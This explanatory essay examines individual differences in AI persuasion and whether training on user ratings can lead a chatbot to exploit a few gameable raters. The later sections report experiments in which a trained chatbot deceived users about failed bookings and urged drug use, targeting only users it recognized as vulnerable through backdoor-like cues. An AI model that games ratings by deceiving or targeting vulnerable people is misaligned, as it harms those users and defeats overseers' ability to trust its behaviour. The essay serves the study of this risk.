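# Which people AI persuades most, and whether training on human ratings can exploit them

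## Average, subgroup and individual effects

AI persuasion is the attempt by an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write more of it), to change what a person believes, prefers or does. Researchers study it partly because hundreds of millions of people now talk with chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and partly because chatbots have become persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that chatbots shifted opinions on British policy more than laypeople, professional canvassers or champion debaters did.

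Findings like this one are averages, so they show how much a group was persuaded overall but not how much each member was. Differences between people matter for understanding persuasion. They also matter for building chatbots, because developers train chatbots on human ratings. If a few people are far easier to sway than the rest, a chatbot might raise its ratings by swaying only them.

### How a persuasion experiment works

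Most of the evidence comes from experiments with the same basic design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used it with 76,977 British adults. Each participant received a random political issue, rated a set of statements about it from 0 to 100, and briefly explained the rating in writing. Participants were then randomly assigned either to chat with a language model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position or to have no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted two to ten exchanges and nine minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, all participants rated the same statements again.

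The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' mean answers at that second measurement. Adjusting for people's answers at the first measurement makes the estimate more precise. The average effect across conditions in the 2025 experiments was 9.4 points.

Studies differ in what they give the comparison group. In the 2026 experiments, control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so both groups spent time typing to a machine. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence views on policy proposals, assigned a quarter of its participants to a control condition. Half of its twelve topics concerned chatbots, and merely talking to one could plausibly change a person's view of them. The election experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) instead compared people who talked to a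 chatbot arguing for one candidate with people who talked to a chatbot arguing for the rival. Their figures for candidate preference therefore measure the difference between two groups that the AI pushed in opposite directions, and are not directly comparable with the difference between people an AI tried to persuade and people it didn't.

Random assignment makes the groups alike before the chat begins. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in three random groups, the opening attitudes averaged 51, 50 and 49, and none of eight traits differed significantly between groups. A simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, shows how a comparison can mislead without random assignment. It has 500 patients and a drug that makes them worse by about half a unit on average. If a doctor knows which patients will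 benefit and treats only those, the treated patients do better than the others by about 2.2 units. When a coin flip decides who is treated, the difference is −0.55, close to the truth. A study would overstate a chatbot's persuasiveness in the same way if the chatbot could pick its own listeners.

Nearly all experiments with this design use people who volunteer for surveys, and participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects may not carry over to real politics. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors recontacted their participants five to ten months later, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

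### Two possible answers for one person

Call one participant *i*. She has two possible answers on the final scale: Yᵢ(1), the answer she would give after the persuasive chat, and Yᵢ(0), the answer she would give without it. Her individual effect is the difference between them:

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

If a participant would answer 58 with the chat and 50 without it, her individual effect is 8 points. The average effect is the mean of these differences over everyone in the study. A subgroup effect is the mean over people who share a measured trait, such as high trust in AI.

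Nobody can observe an individual effect, because each participant either had the chat or did not, and her answer in the other condition remains hypothetical. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) traces to a 1986 article by Holland. The average effect can still be estimated, because the mean of the individual differences equals the difference between the mean answers with and without the chat, and each of two random groups supplies one of those means. This does not work for other summaries. For instance, the difference between the two groups' medians is generally not the median individual effect.

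Measuring a person before and after the chat doesn't establish how much the chat moved her. If she answered 50 before and 58 after, the chat's effect was 8 points only if she would have stayed at exactly 50 without it, and no data can confirm that. Spending several minutes thinking about the issue and writing down her reasons could have changed her answer on its own. The textbook gives the example of a headache that goes away after an aspirin but might have gone away by itself. It treats the person before the pill and the person after it as two different cases, each with one outcome missing.

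Lin and colleagues found that among Canadian supporters of Mark Carney who had put their likelihood of voting at 100 per cent, the stated likelihood fell by 1.2 points after a chat with a pro-Carney AI. This is more likely to be regression to the mean than a sign that the chatbot discouraged its own side, because people who start at the top of a scale can only move down. They give the same explanation for a similar dip in their Polish data.

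*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), another textbook, allows one exception. If identical twins were split between the two groups, the difference in their outcomes would reveal an individual effect, provided that only the treatment could make those outcomes differ. That assumption might be tolerable for height, but it isn't for opinions on rail fares.

### The same average from different people

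Suppose an experiment on 1,000 people finds an average effect of 4 points. All 1,000 could have moved by 4 points, or 100 could have moved by 40 points while the other 900 didn't move. The average would also be 4 if 200 people moved 40 points towards the AI's position, 100 moved 40 points away from it, and the other 700 didn't move.

A 40-point shift can move a person from firm opposition (30, say) to clear support (70), whereas a four-point shift seldom moves anyone across the middle of the scale. The 100 people in the second case are the tail, the small share of a population with the largest individual effects. Most of the argument over who is persuadable is about whether real populations have a long tail or almost none.

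Subgroup effects show only part of the variation between individuals. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people trust AI a good deal, and they include 60 of the 100 people who moved. The subgroup effect for trusting people is then 60 × 40 / 300, or 8 points. For the other 700 it is 40 × 40 / 700, or about 2.3 points. The average weighted by group size is still 4. A researcher could correctly report that trusting people moved more than three times as far as the rest on average. But 240 of the 300 trusting people did not move at all, and 40 of the people who moved are in the other group. Even a large subgroup difference can greatly understate how far the most persuadable people moved, which here was 40 points.

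### Moderators, ceilings and causal forests

A moderator is a trait, measured before the persuasion, with which the size of the effect varies. It has to be measured beforehand because a good conversation with a chatbot may itself raise trust in chatbots, and trust measured afterwards would then be partly a result of the persuasion. *DeliberationBench* therefore asked about trust before the chat. To test a moderator, researchers check whether the effect is larger at one level of the trait than at another. A study that tests many traits will find some differences by luck, so careful researchers demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 traits in this way, though for the AI's lead over human persuaders and not for the AI's own effect. Two traits passed the test, namely how far people already agreed with the position and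 how much they knew about the issue. Because nobody assigns people to be trusting or well informed, a trait that goes with larger effects may not be what causes them.

A ceiling effect is an apparent lack of persuasion in people whose answers are already at the end of the scale. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the median Trump supporter put the likelihood of voting at 100 per cent before the chat. Among Trump supporters who had answered less than 100, a pro-Trump chat left the stated likelihood 4.0 points higher than a pro-Harris chat did; among those already at 100, the gap was 0.8. For Harris supporters the equivalent figures were 5.2 and 0.5. The scale could not record an increase for people already at 100, so the smaller gaps are not evidence that committed voters resist persuasion. Comparisons between people who are certain of their opinion and people who are not have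 the same problem, because those who are certain tend to answer at the ends of the scale. The 2025 team chose its first ten issues partly for their moderate public support, to keep answers away from both ends.

A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches many traits at once for groups with different effects. Wager and Athey (2015) developed it in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, in response to the worry that researchers will search through subgroups and report only the extreme ones. The method draws a random portion of the participants and splits them in two by some trait, for example age above or below 45. The standard rule, as described in *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), a study of the euro, is to choose the trait and cut-off that make the effects on the two sides differ most. The method keeps splitting each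 side in the same way until it has many small groups, which together form a tree. In each group, it subtracts the mean answer of the people without the chat from the mean answer of those with it. One set of people determines the splits and a separate set supplies the estimates, so that a split that arose by chance doesn't exaggerate the estimated difference. Averaging over many trees gives an estimated effect for any combination of traits. Lin and colleagues ran a causal forest on their Canadian data with 19 traits, from income and belief in God to trust in AI. The estimates are still subgroup effects, though for narrowly defined subgroups. Two people with identical traits get the same estimate, even if one of them moved 40 points and the other none.

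### How ratings become a reward

After the first stage of training, a language model can continue almost any kind of text, good or bad. Developers then use human judgements to shape what it produces. Paid annotators have supplied most of these judgements. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), developers are also increasingly interested in ordinary users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which are free to collect and fit the commercial aim of satisfying customers. Annotators and users are both raters, meaning people whose judgements of an AI's output are used to train it.

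To train a model on human ratings, developers first turn the ratings into numbers, with a high number for a thumbs up and a low one for a thumbs down. Because people cannot rate every possible reply, developers often train a second model on the ratings they have to predict what rating a new reply would get. The resulting score is called the reward. During training, the model repeatedly produces replies, each reply gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

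Training to maximize a score can worsen anything the score doesn't measure. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a listener's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For the open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect. It also lowered the share of accurate claims, which the score didn't measure, by 2.2 points.

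Ordinary ratings measure approval, which a system can win either by giving a better reply or by leading the rater to think well of a worse one. Both earn the same thumbs up in training. Williams and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that fails to book a ticket. A customer who cannot see the error will be happier to read that the booking went through. A rater's persuadability matters because the easier a rater is to mislead, the more easily a system can win approval for a worse reply.

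A gameable rater is one who can be led to give high ratings to harmful or false output. Besides gullible people, Williams and colleagues list people who like to hear their own views confirmed, people who give their rating before the harm shows up, people who cannot see what the system actually did, and a few who want harmful output and reward it on purpose. Some of these weaknesses belong to almost everyone; for example, no customer can see the failed booking. Others vary a great deal from person to person, and only these create a tail of unusually gameable raters.

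Where such a tail exists, a system can get more approval by targeting, which means behaving differently toward people it judges easier to sway. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an honest reply gets a thumbs up from 700 of 1,000 raters, while a manipulative reply gets one from 95 of the 100 gameable raters but only 360 of the other 900. Used on everybody, the manipulative reply gets 455 thumbs up, and training would discard it. Used only on the gameable 100, with honest replies for the rest, it brings the total to 95 + 630 = 725, more than honest replies get alone. Williams and colleagues tested this possibility on simulated users. Targeting differs from tailoring, which adapts the message to each person and can be applied to everybody, as when a chatbot argues against the particular reasons each participant has given.

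People who are easily persuaded in the experiments are not necessarily easy to exploit as raters in training, though the two traits are related. Someone whose opinion of a housing policy moves 40 points after hearing true and relevant facts has responded well to evidence, and may be a very demanding rater. The experiments measure opinions on public questions, whereas a rater judges the reply itself. Evidence about who changes their mind in a survey therefore bears on training only to the extent that the same people are also easy to mislead about what a chatbot has done for them.

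Two questions remain. The first is which people AI persuades most, and whether education, prior certainty, reflective thinking or trust in AI predicts who they are. The second is whether a few easily persuaded raters are enough for a system to learn to exploit them in training, or whether everyone else's ratings prevent this.

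## The view that persuasion moves most people by similar amounts

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2022) argues that almost everyone moves at least a little in the direction of the information they receive, and that groups who disagree about politics respond in roughly the same way. Other theories of persuasion usually hold that the effect depends heavily on the listener, so that a small average effect hides people who moved a long way, people who did not move, and people who moved the wrong way. If Coppock is right and the pattern holds for chatbots, few if any people are probably much easier to persuade than the rest. A system that learns from human ratings would then gain little by singling out a few raters.

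### Persuasion in parallel

The book's title describes a graph of support for a policy against what people have read about it, with arguments against the policy on the left, no argument in the middle and arguments in favour on the right. Democrats and Republicans each get a line. The lines can be far apart, because the parties disagree before anyone reads anything. Coppock claims that the lines have about the same slope, meaning that an argument shifts both parties in the same direction and by a similar amount on average. He makes the same claim about young and old people, men and women, black and white people, and people with more and less education.

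Coppock (2021), in a draft of the book, separates a strong form of the thesis from a weak one. In the strong form, information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He concedes that this is easy to refute, since a large enough experiment could detect the difference between a 3-point effect on Democrats and a 5-point effect on Republicans, but he thinks gaps of that size rarely matter in politics. The weak form is that backlash does not occur, meaning that no argument moves one group towards its conclusion and another away from it. None of the experiments in the book produced a backlash. Coppock also cites Porter and Wood (2020), who tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and found no backlash.

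The thesis covers only facts and arguments that push opinion in a particular direction. Coppock excludes group cues, his term for messages about who supports what. News that congressional Republicans back a bill, for example, usually raises support for it among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. The thesis therefore covers a chatbot that argues for a housing policy with facts, but a chatbot that campaigns for a named candidate also gives a strong group cue.

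Coppock thinks people who disagree strongly respond alike because they behave roughly like Bayesian reasoners who read evidence in similar ways, according to John Sides's summary in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a transcript of five political scientists discussing Coppock's book. A Bayesian reasoner multiplies her odds that a claim is true by a factor that reflects how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Two people who agree on the factor will move in the same direction however far apart they start. With a factor of 1.5, a person who gives the claim a 50 per cent chance moves to 60, a person at 20 moves to about 27, and a person at 95 moves to about 97. So even on this account, people who are nearly certain should move less on a percentage scale. Andrew Little, another of the critics, asked how anyone could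 apply Bayes's rule to an attitude, since favouring a policy is not the same as assigning it a probability of being true.

Coppock's opening example also shows how loosely he uses "parallel". With Emily Ekins and David Kirby, he had some people read a 1,000-word newspaper piece in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a 14.5 per cent flat tax, while others read nothing. Everyone then rated the idea of a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among 860 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the piece raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats. All four effects point the same way, as the thesis predicts. But in the Mechanical Turk sample, the effect on Republicans was about twice as large, and the gap of 0.59 points is more than twice its standard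 error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.25. Ten days later, Republicans in that sample kept 80 per cent of the effect and Democrats 58 per cent, so the remaining effect was nearly three times as large for Republicans (about 0.90 points against 0.31).

Sides asked whether persuasion still counts as parallel when one party moves two or three times as far as the other. According to Sides, Coppock replied that equal shifts in underlying opinion can appear as unequal shifts on a survey scale, for example if one group starts near the end of the scale. That may be true of the flat-tax answers, but it also makes the thesis harder to refute, because nobody can observe the underlying opinion. The evidence that groups move in the same direction is much stronger than the evidence that they move by the same amount.

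The best evidence that persuasion moves most people by similar amounts comes from comparing samples. Survey experiments on volunteers from an online marketplace tend to give about the same average effects as experiments on nationally representative samples. That would be surprising if some groups were far more responsive than others, because the two kinds of sample contain those groups in different proportions. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) examined 27 original experiments and their replications, with 101,745 responses in all. In most cases the effects were similar across subgroups, though they found exceptions.

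### Fifty-nine experiments on campaign advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested whether the effects of advertisements varied during a real campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March 2016 and the American presidential election that November, they recruited 1,000 or 2,000 people to represent the country. In a typical week, they showed each participant one of two current campaign advertisements, both of them, or an advertisement for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they intended to vote. By Election Day, they had run 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 people. Researchers studying when persuasion works usually have to compare studies with different samples, questions and methods. Here the sampling, questions and methods stayed the same,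 so differences between results had to come from the advertisements, the timing, the audience or chance.

On average, an advertisement moved people's opinion of the candidate it concerned by 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on opinion of the candidate was 0.035 points larger for Democrats than for Republicans (standard error 0.035) and 0.023 points larger for independents than for Republicans (standard error 0.051). There was no evidence that independents moved further than anyone else. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. The clearest difference was that Democrats responded to pro-Democratic advertisements (0.106 points) and not to pro-Republican ones (−0.026), while Republicans responded about equally to both.

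The experiments also illustrate how chance can make an audience look unusually persuadable. In one comparison in May, an advertisement seemed to backfire by nearly half a point, and in one in October, an advertisement seemed to succeed by more than half a point. If journals had printed only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen these two and a couple of others, and could have theorized about what made those advertisements or viewers special. Alongside the other results, they look like ordinary random variation in samples of 1,000. Any single small study that reports an especially persuadable group deserves the same suspicion.

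Although the experiments were large, they tested few differences between people. Coppock and colleagues compared effects by participants' party and home state, but by no other personal trait. They used education, age and income only to make their estimates more precise. They did not measure interest in politics, personality or need for cognition (roughly, how much a person enjoys thinking hard), because they had spent their budget on many short surveys instead of a few long ones.

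The effects also varied among the groups they did compare. When they split the results by party and by type of state, a test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects on opinion of the candidates were equal (p = 0.0002). They estimated the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.15 points, about three times the average effect. This spread combines differences between advertisements with differences between audiences. They call the spread small because an effect two standard deviations above the average would be only about 0.35 points on a five-point scale.

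The view that persuasion moves most people by similar amounts is fair for campaign advertising. When the average effect is 0.05 points, an audience that responds three times as strongly still moves by only 0.15 points. The view applies less easily to chatbots, whose average effects are much larger. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, compared with 9.4 overall, though part of that gap is probably a ceiling effect.

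### What adapting the message adds

If people differed greatly in what persuades them, a chatbot with information about its listener should be much more persuasive than one without it. Most of the AI evidence for the uniform view comes from tests of this prediction. Political campaigns call using such information microtargeting, but these studies test how well tailored messages work, rather than how well campaigns choose whom to contact.

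Hackenburg and colleagues tested three forms of tailoring in experiments that covered 19 models and 707 issues. In the simplest, the chatbot's instructions included the participant's initial rating and the reasons she had written for it. In another, the team trained models further on conversations that came with this information and nine more facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party. In the most elaborate, a reward model used the same facts to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. Pooled across the three forms, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No form added more than 1 point in any experiment. The gain is almost certainly real, but it is less than a twentieth of the average effect.

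Instructions that had nothing to do with the listener had a larger effect. Chatbots told to focus on facts and evidence were 2.3 points more persuasive than chatbots told only to be persuasive. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. This fits Coppock's account well. If persuasion comes from a large supply of relevant-sounding information, and that information moves most people, a persuader has little need to know who is listening.

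The comparison understates the effect of tailoring in one respect. Any chatbot adapts to a person as soon as she types an objection, so even the conversations without personal information were partly tailored. The 0.43 points measure only the effect of adding personal information.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, avoided this problem by including single messages that participants couldn't reply to. They ran two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools should handle political topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's stated view, or for one side if the participant was neutral. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 wrote after receiving their answers about age, religion, income, party and other traits. Two further groups chatted with GPT-4 for six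 turns, and the control groups read or chatted about board games.

All but one of the persuasive conditions moved opinion significantly, by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed a gain of 0.43 points. The two teams' results are therefore consistent, and both are evidence against a large advantage from telling a model a person's background. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had earlier run a similar test with 8,587 people and four political issues, in which GPT-4 wrote messages to fit each person's demographic and political data. Argyle and colleagues summarize that result as little gain from customization.

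Argyle and colleagues also report "striking homogeneity" across participants who began with conservative, liberal or neutral views. They mean that the four kinds of persuasion worked about equally well within each of these groups, not that the groups were equally persuadable. For example, GPT-4 moved people with liberal views further on schools than on immigration, and the researchers say they cannot explain why from their data. The groups were also small: in the schools experiment, each condition had between 49 and 68 people with liberal views, too few to compare them precisely with anyone else.

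Other experiments favour tailoring. Argyle and colleagues cite two teams who found significant benefits from messages tailored by a language model. One of them, Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), ran a randomized trial in which people debated with GPT-4 (*On the conversational persuasiveness of large language models*). The debate format alone cannot explain the benefit, because Hackenburg and colleagues also used live conversations. The value of tailoring may instead depend on the topic. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested messages in advance and used machine learning to work out which ones suited which kinds of people. The benefit differed substantially between the two policies they studied, and it was smaller in a second experiment simulating a less common campaign situation.

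Tappin and colleagues also found that matching messages to a single attribute gave as much of an advantage as matching them to several, co-author David Rand told MIT News. According to MIT Sloan, combining ideology, age and moral values, for example, brought no further benefit. So people do differ in which arguments suit them, which strict parallelism would rule out, but campaigns seem able to predict these differences only coarsely. For policy arguments by chatbots, I would put more weight on the small gains in the 2025 experiments than on the larger benefits elsewhere, because the 2025 experiments covered far more people and issues.

 

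### What the study of authorship labels tested

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels change how persuasive a message is, though at first sight it seems to compare persuasion across many kinds of people. The researchers had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. The team report that this pattern held across party, education, age, prior knowledge and experience with AI.

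The researchers tested whether the label's effect differed between groups, not whether the messages persuaded some groups more than others. If a message moved people without a degree by 15 points and people with a degree by 5, whatever the label, the label's effect would be zero in both groups and the test would find no difference between them. The label's effect differed only by age, with older people responding about 3 points less well to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment therefore gives no evidence on whether education, age or party predicts who is easier to persuade.

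The 9.74 points are a before-and-after change with no comparison group, because every participant read a message. The figure is therefore also not an average effect of the kind measured in the chatbot experiments. The researchers chose policies that few people had discussed or held firm views on, to give persuasion the best chance of working.

### Adapting the message and choosing the listener

A small gain from tailoring means that a message made for a particular person works about as well on her as a general one. She may still be much easier or harder to persuade than her neighbour. If either of two arguments moves Ann by 20 points and Ben by none, tailoring gains nothing, because the average is 10 points whichever argument each of them hears. But a persuader who targets only Ann gets 20 points per conversation, twice that average.

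Now suppose that one argument moves Ann by 20 points and Ben by none, while the other moves Ben by 20 and Ann by none. Tailoring raises the average from 10 to 20 points. Targeting adds nothing further, because Ann and Ben are equally easy to move with the right argument. Experiments on tailoring measure this second kind of difference, in which argument suits whom. The small gains that Hackenburg and colleagues found could therefore occur even if a few people respond to almost any argument and most respond to none. For the same reason, the benefit of tailoring in the debates with GPT-4 is not evidence of a long tail.

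A system that learns from ratings could likewise benefit from targeting without tailoring. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, the system had to identify the 100 gameable ones but did not have to adapt the manipulative reply to any of them.

### Equal averages, different individuals

Coppock (2019), in an early draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, wrote that everyone updates in the same direction and by about the same amount. By 2021 he was defining parallel persuasion as equal average effects in different groups, which is what his experiments can measure. The advertising study ends with the broader claim that effectiveness does not vary greatly "from person to person", but its evidence about people consists of averages for Democrats, Republicans and independents in different kinds of state.

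Statisticians write the subgroup effect for people who share a trait Xᵢ as E[τᵢ | Xᵢ]. The variation in individual effects across a whole population then splits into two parts:

Var(τᵢ) = Var(E[τᵢ | Xᵢ]) + E[Var(τᵢ | Xᵢ)]

Variation in how much people are persuaded has two parts: the variation between group averages, and the variation among people within each group, averaged over the groups. Comparing Democrats with Republicans measures only the first part.

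If 50 of 500 Democrats and 50 of 500 Republicans move by 40 points and the rest do not move, both parties have an average effect of 4 points. Persuasion is then parallel across the parties, but individual effects have a standard deviation of 12 points, and all of that variation is within the parties. Most of the variation can also be within groups when their averages differ. In the earlier example of people who do and do not trust AI, the difference between the two groups accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in individual effects.

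The uniform view also assumes that people within a group differ about as little in how persuadable they are as the groups do from one another. Coppock's results lend this some support. If a small set of people were extremely persuadable, and were also younger, less educated or more often in one party, the averages for those groups would differ, and across many experiments they differ little. But this argument fails if persuadable people are spread evenly across the groups that researchers compare. Whether a person has ever thought about rail fares, for instance, might strongly affect how far a chatbot moves her, and might have little to do with her party or age. James Druckman, another of the book's critics, noted that Coppock had not explored people's ability and motivation to think a message through. Studies that measure education, certainty and trust in AI find some differences, though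 these too are averages over groups.

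## The view that a few easily swayed raters are enough

Even if most people respond to persuasion in much the same way, a system that learns from ratings could still gain by targeting the exceptions. According to Williams and colleagues, a system rated both by people it can game and by people it can't can earn the highest possible reward only by treating the two groups differently.

Several things have to be true for this to happen. Some raters must rate a harmful reply above a good one. The system must be able to tell those raters apart from the others, using the conversation or information it has stored about them. It must also give some of them a harmful reply during training, since training can only reinforce replies the system has produced. Finally, it needs enough of their ratings to learn the pattern.

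Williams and colleagues argue that a model could learn to target gameable users from a small share of its ratings, provided the absolute number is large enough. On a service with 100 million users, one user in 10,000 comes to 10,000 people. They point out that a language model can likewise write about Paris even if far less than 5 per cent of its training text is about Paris.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

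To test the argument, Williams and colleagues used simulated thumbs up and thumbs down to train a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. Users talked to a chatbot therapist about problems such as addiction, gambling or anger, or asked for help booking a trip with a tool that always failed. In the other two settings, they sought advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, or asked political questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users, writing any follow-up messages and predicting their ratings, except in the advice setting, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini predicted the ratings.

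Each round of training followed the same steps:

1. The current version of the chatbot held thousands of conversations, each from a different opening situation.
2. A language model read each conversation along with a description of the user, and predicted how that user would rate the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down", and trained only on those.
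4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization adjusted the chatbot so that replies like the first group became more likely and replies like the second became less likely.

The next round began with the adjusted chatbot and new situations, and the team continued until the ratings stopped rising. They chose this algorithm because it can learn from single replies marked as liked or disliked, which is what a thumbs button collects. Many other methods need a person to compare two replies to the same message.

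The team first made all the simulated users gameable. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The therapist encouraged drug use, theft and violence. The booking assistant told users that a failed booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. The adviser left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme opinions. The speed surprised the researchers because the original model had behaved well almost everywhere, and the algorithm could not search for harmful replies. It could only reinforce small differences that turned up by chance.

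### Two gameable users in a hundred

No customer can see that a booking has failed, so it is reasonable to treat every customer as gameable in that setting. But in therapy, many people would rate a hard truth above encouragement to do something they know is bad for them. The researchers therefore made only a small share of the therapy users gameable.

The two groups differed in how they rated replies and in the notes the chatbot received about them. In the situations about overspending, for example, the researchers told the rating model that a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and that a non-gameable user wanted it to advise against overspending. The notes resembled a memory of earlier sessions. They implied that a gameable user was gullible or depended too much on the therapist, and that a non-gameable user was independent.

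Williams and colleagues report that when 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot behaved harmfully with them and appropriately with almost everybody else. They also report that gameable users received almost the same amount of harmful behaviour whatever their share of the population.

A chatbot trained with 10 per cent gameable users could respond very differently to the same message after a small change in its notes about the user. In one comparison, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days wrote that he was exhausted and wondered whether to take a little to get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the therapist, the chatbot urged him to take it. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it praised him for staying clean and suggested exercise or meditation.

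Even shorter notes could change the reply. When a user with no notes asked whether to try methamphetamine, the chatbot advised strongly against it, but when the notes had two lines about dependence on the therapist, it recommended the drug. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, although attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose and this one developed from ratings alone.

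These gameable users differ from the easily persuaded people in opinion experiments, because they already wanted to take the drug or overspend and gave high ratings to a chatbot that agreed with them. The chatbot could earn those ratings by recognizing what they wanted to hear, without changing their minds. The advice setting comes closer to persuasion, because its users were undecided and the chatbot made them more likely to choose the harmful option. But the researchers didn't mix gameable and non-gameable users there. They also assumed that users who made the harmful choice would enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards, an assumption they call unrealistic. The 2 per cent result therefore shows that training can target people who reward agreement, but not that it can target people whose opinions are easy to change.

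### How the chatbot recognizes gameable users

Notes describing a user as gullible make the chatbot's task easy. In further experiments, where half of the therapy users were gameable, the researchers replaced these notes with other cues.

In one version, gameable and non-gameable users differed only in their favourite colour. The notes for a gameable user might mention a lucky red armband, and those for a non-gameable user a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully with the people who liked red, faster than it had learned to target gullible people. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful, so that it took longer to produce harmful replies by chance. Apparently, any trait that correlates with how people rate could serve as a cue, even one unrelated to their vulnerability.

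In other versions, the chatbot had no notes, only the user's messages. When the opening message made the user's type fairly clear, such as by asking whether a few cigarettes would really be so terrible, the chatbot again learned quickly. When the openings were hard to tell apart, it struggled if it could reply only once but had no trouble with a second exchange.

The hardest version gave both types of user identical openings, so only their later messages could distinguish them. After training, 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of conversations with the others. The chatbot had learned to tell the users apart, but it made many mistakes. The researchers used a language model to judge harm, and it often didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it also read that the user was gullible. They estimate that without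 this information the measured rate could not go much above 85 per cent, so 75 per cent may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

Simulated users probably revealed themselves more readily than real people would. Those who wrote follow-up messages had instructions to press the chatbot for decisive answers and to want their feelings validated. A real person might never make such wishes clear, or might do so only after weeks of conversation. But a deployed chatbot that remembers past conversations could have weeks of them to draw on.

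Williams and colleagues also didn't test rare gameable users together with weak cues. They tested 2 per cent gameable users with explicit notes, and the weaker cues with an even mix of gameable and other users. If 2 per cent of users were gameable and the chatbot made mistakes as often as it did with identical openings, about 13 other users would receive a harmful reply for every gameable user who did. The other users would tend to rate it badly. The researchers expect the error rates to change with the share of gameable users, because a chatbot that can't reliably identify gameable users gains less from a harmful reply when they are rare.

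### The best-rated and worst-rated conversations

The researchers' selection of training conversations may have given the gameable users extra weight. Each conversation in a round had its own opening situation, and the researchers picked the best-rated and worst-rated sixteenths of the whole collection. They therefore compared replies to one user with replies to other users, not with alternative replies to the same user.

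In an invented example, a round has 3,200 conversations, 64 of them (2 per cent) with gameable users. The researchers train on the 200 best-rated and the 200 worst-rated. Half of the gameable users happen to receive encouragement and rate it 10, while the other half receive sound advice and rate it 1. If nearly everyone else gives ratings between 4 and 8, all 64 conversations with gameable users are selected. They make up 16 per cent of the 400 training examples, eight times these users' share of the population. If the researchers had instead generated several replies to each opening and kept the best and worst reply to each, gameable users would have supplied exactly 2 per cent of the examples.

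This extra weight depends on gameable users giving more extreme ratings than other people. If the others also rated sound advice very high and bad advice very low, the gameable share of the training data would stay close to 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues don't report what share of the selected conversations came from gameable users, so the size of the extra weight in their experiment is unknown.

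Real thumbs data could be skewed in a similar way, because people choose whether to press the button. The researchers treat a thumbs up or down as a sign of an especially good or bad conversation. If people who crave agreement press the button more often than others, a developer who trains on every press unintentionally gives them extra weight, and if they press it less often, they get less weight than their share of users.

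### Why standard tests found nothing

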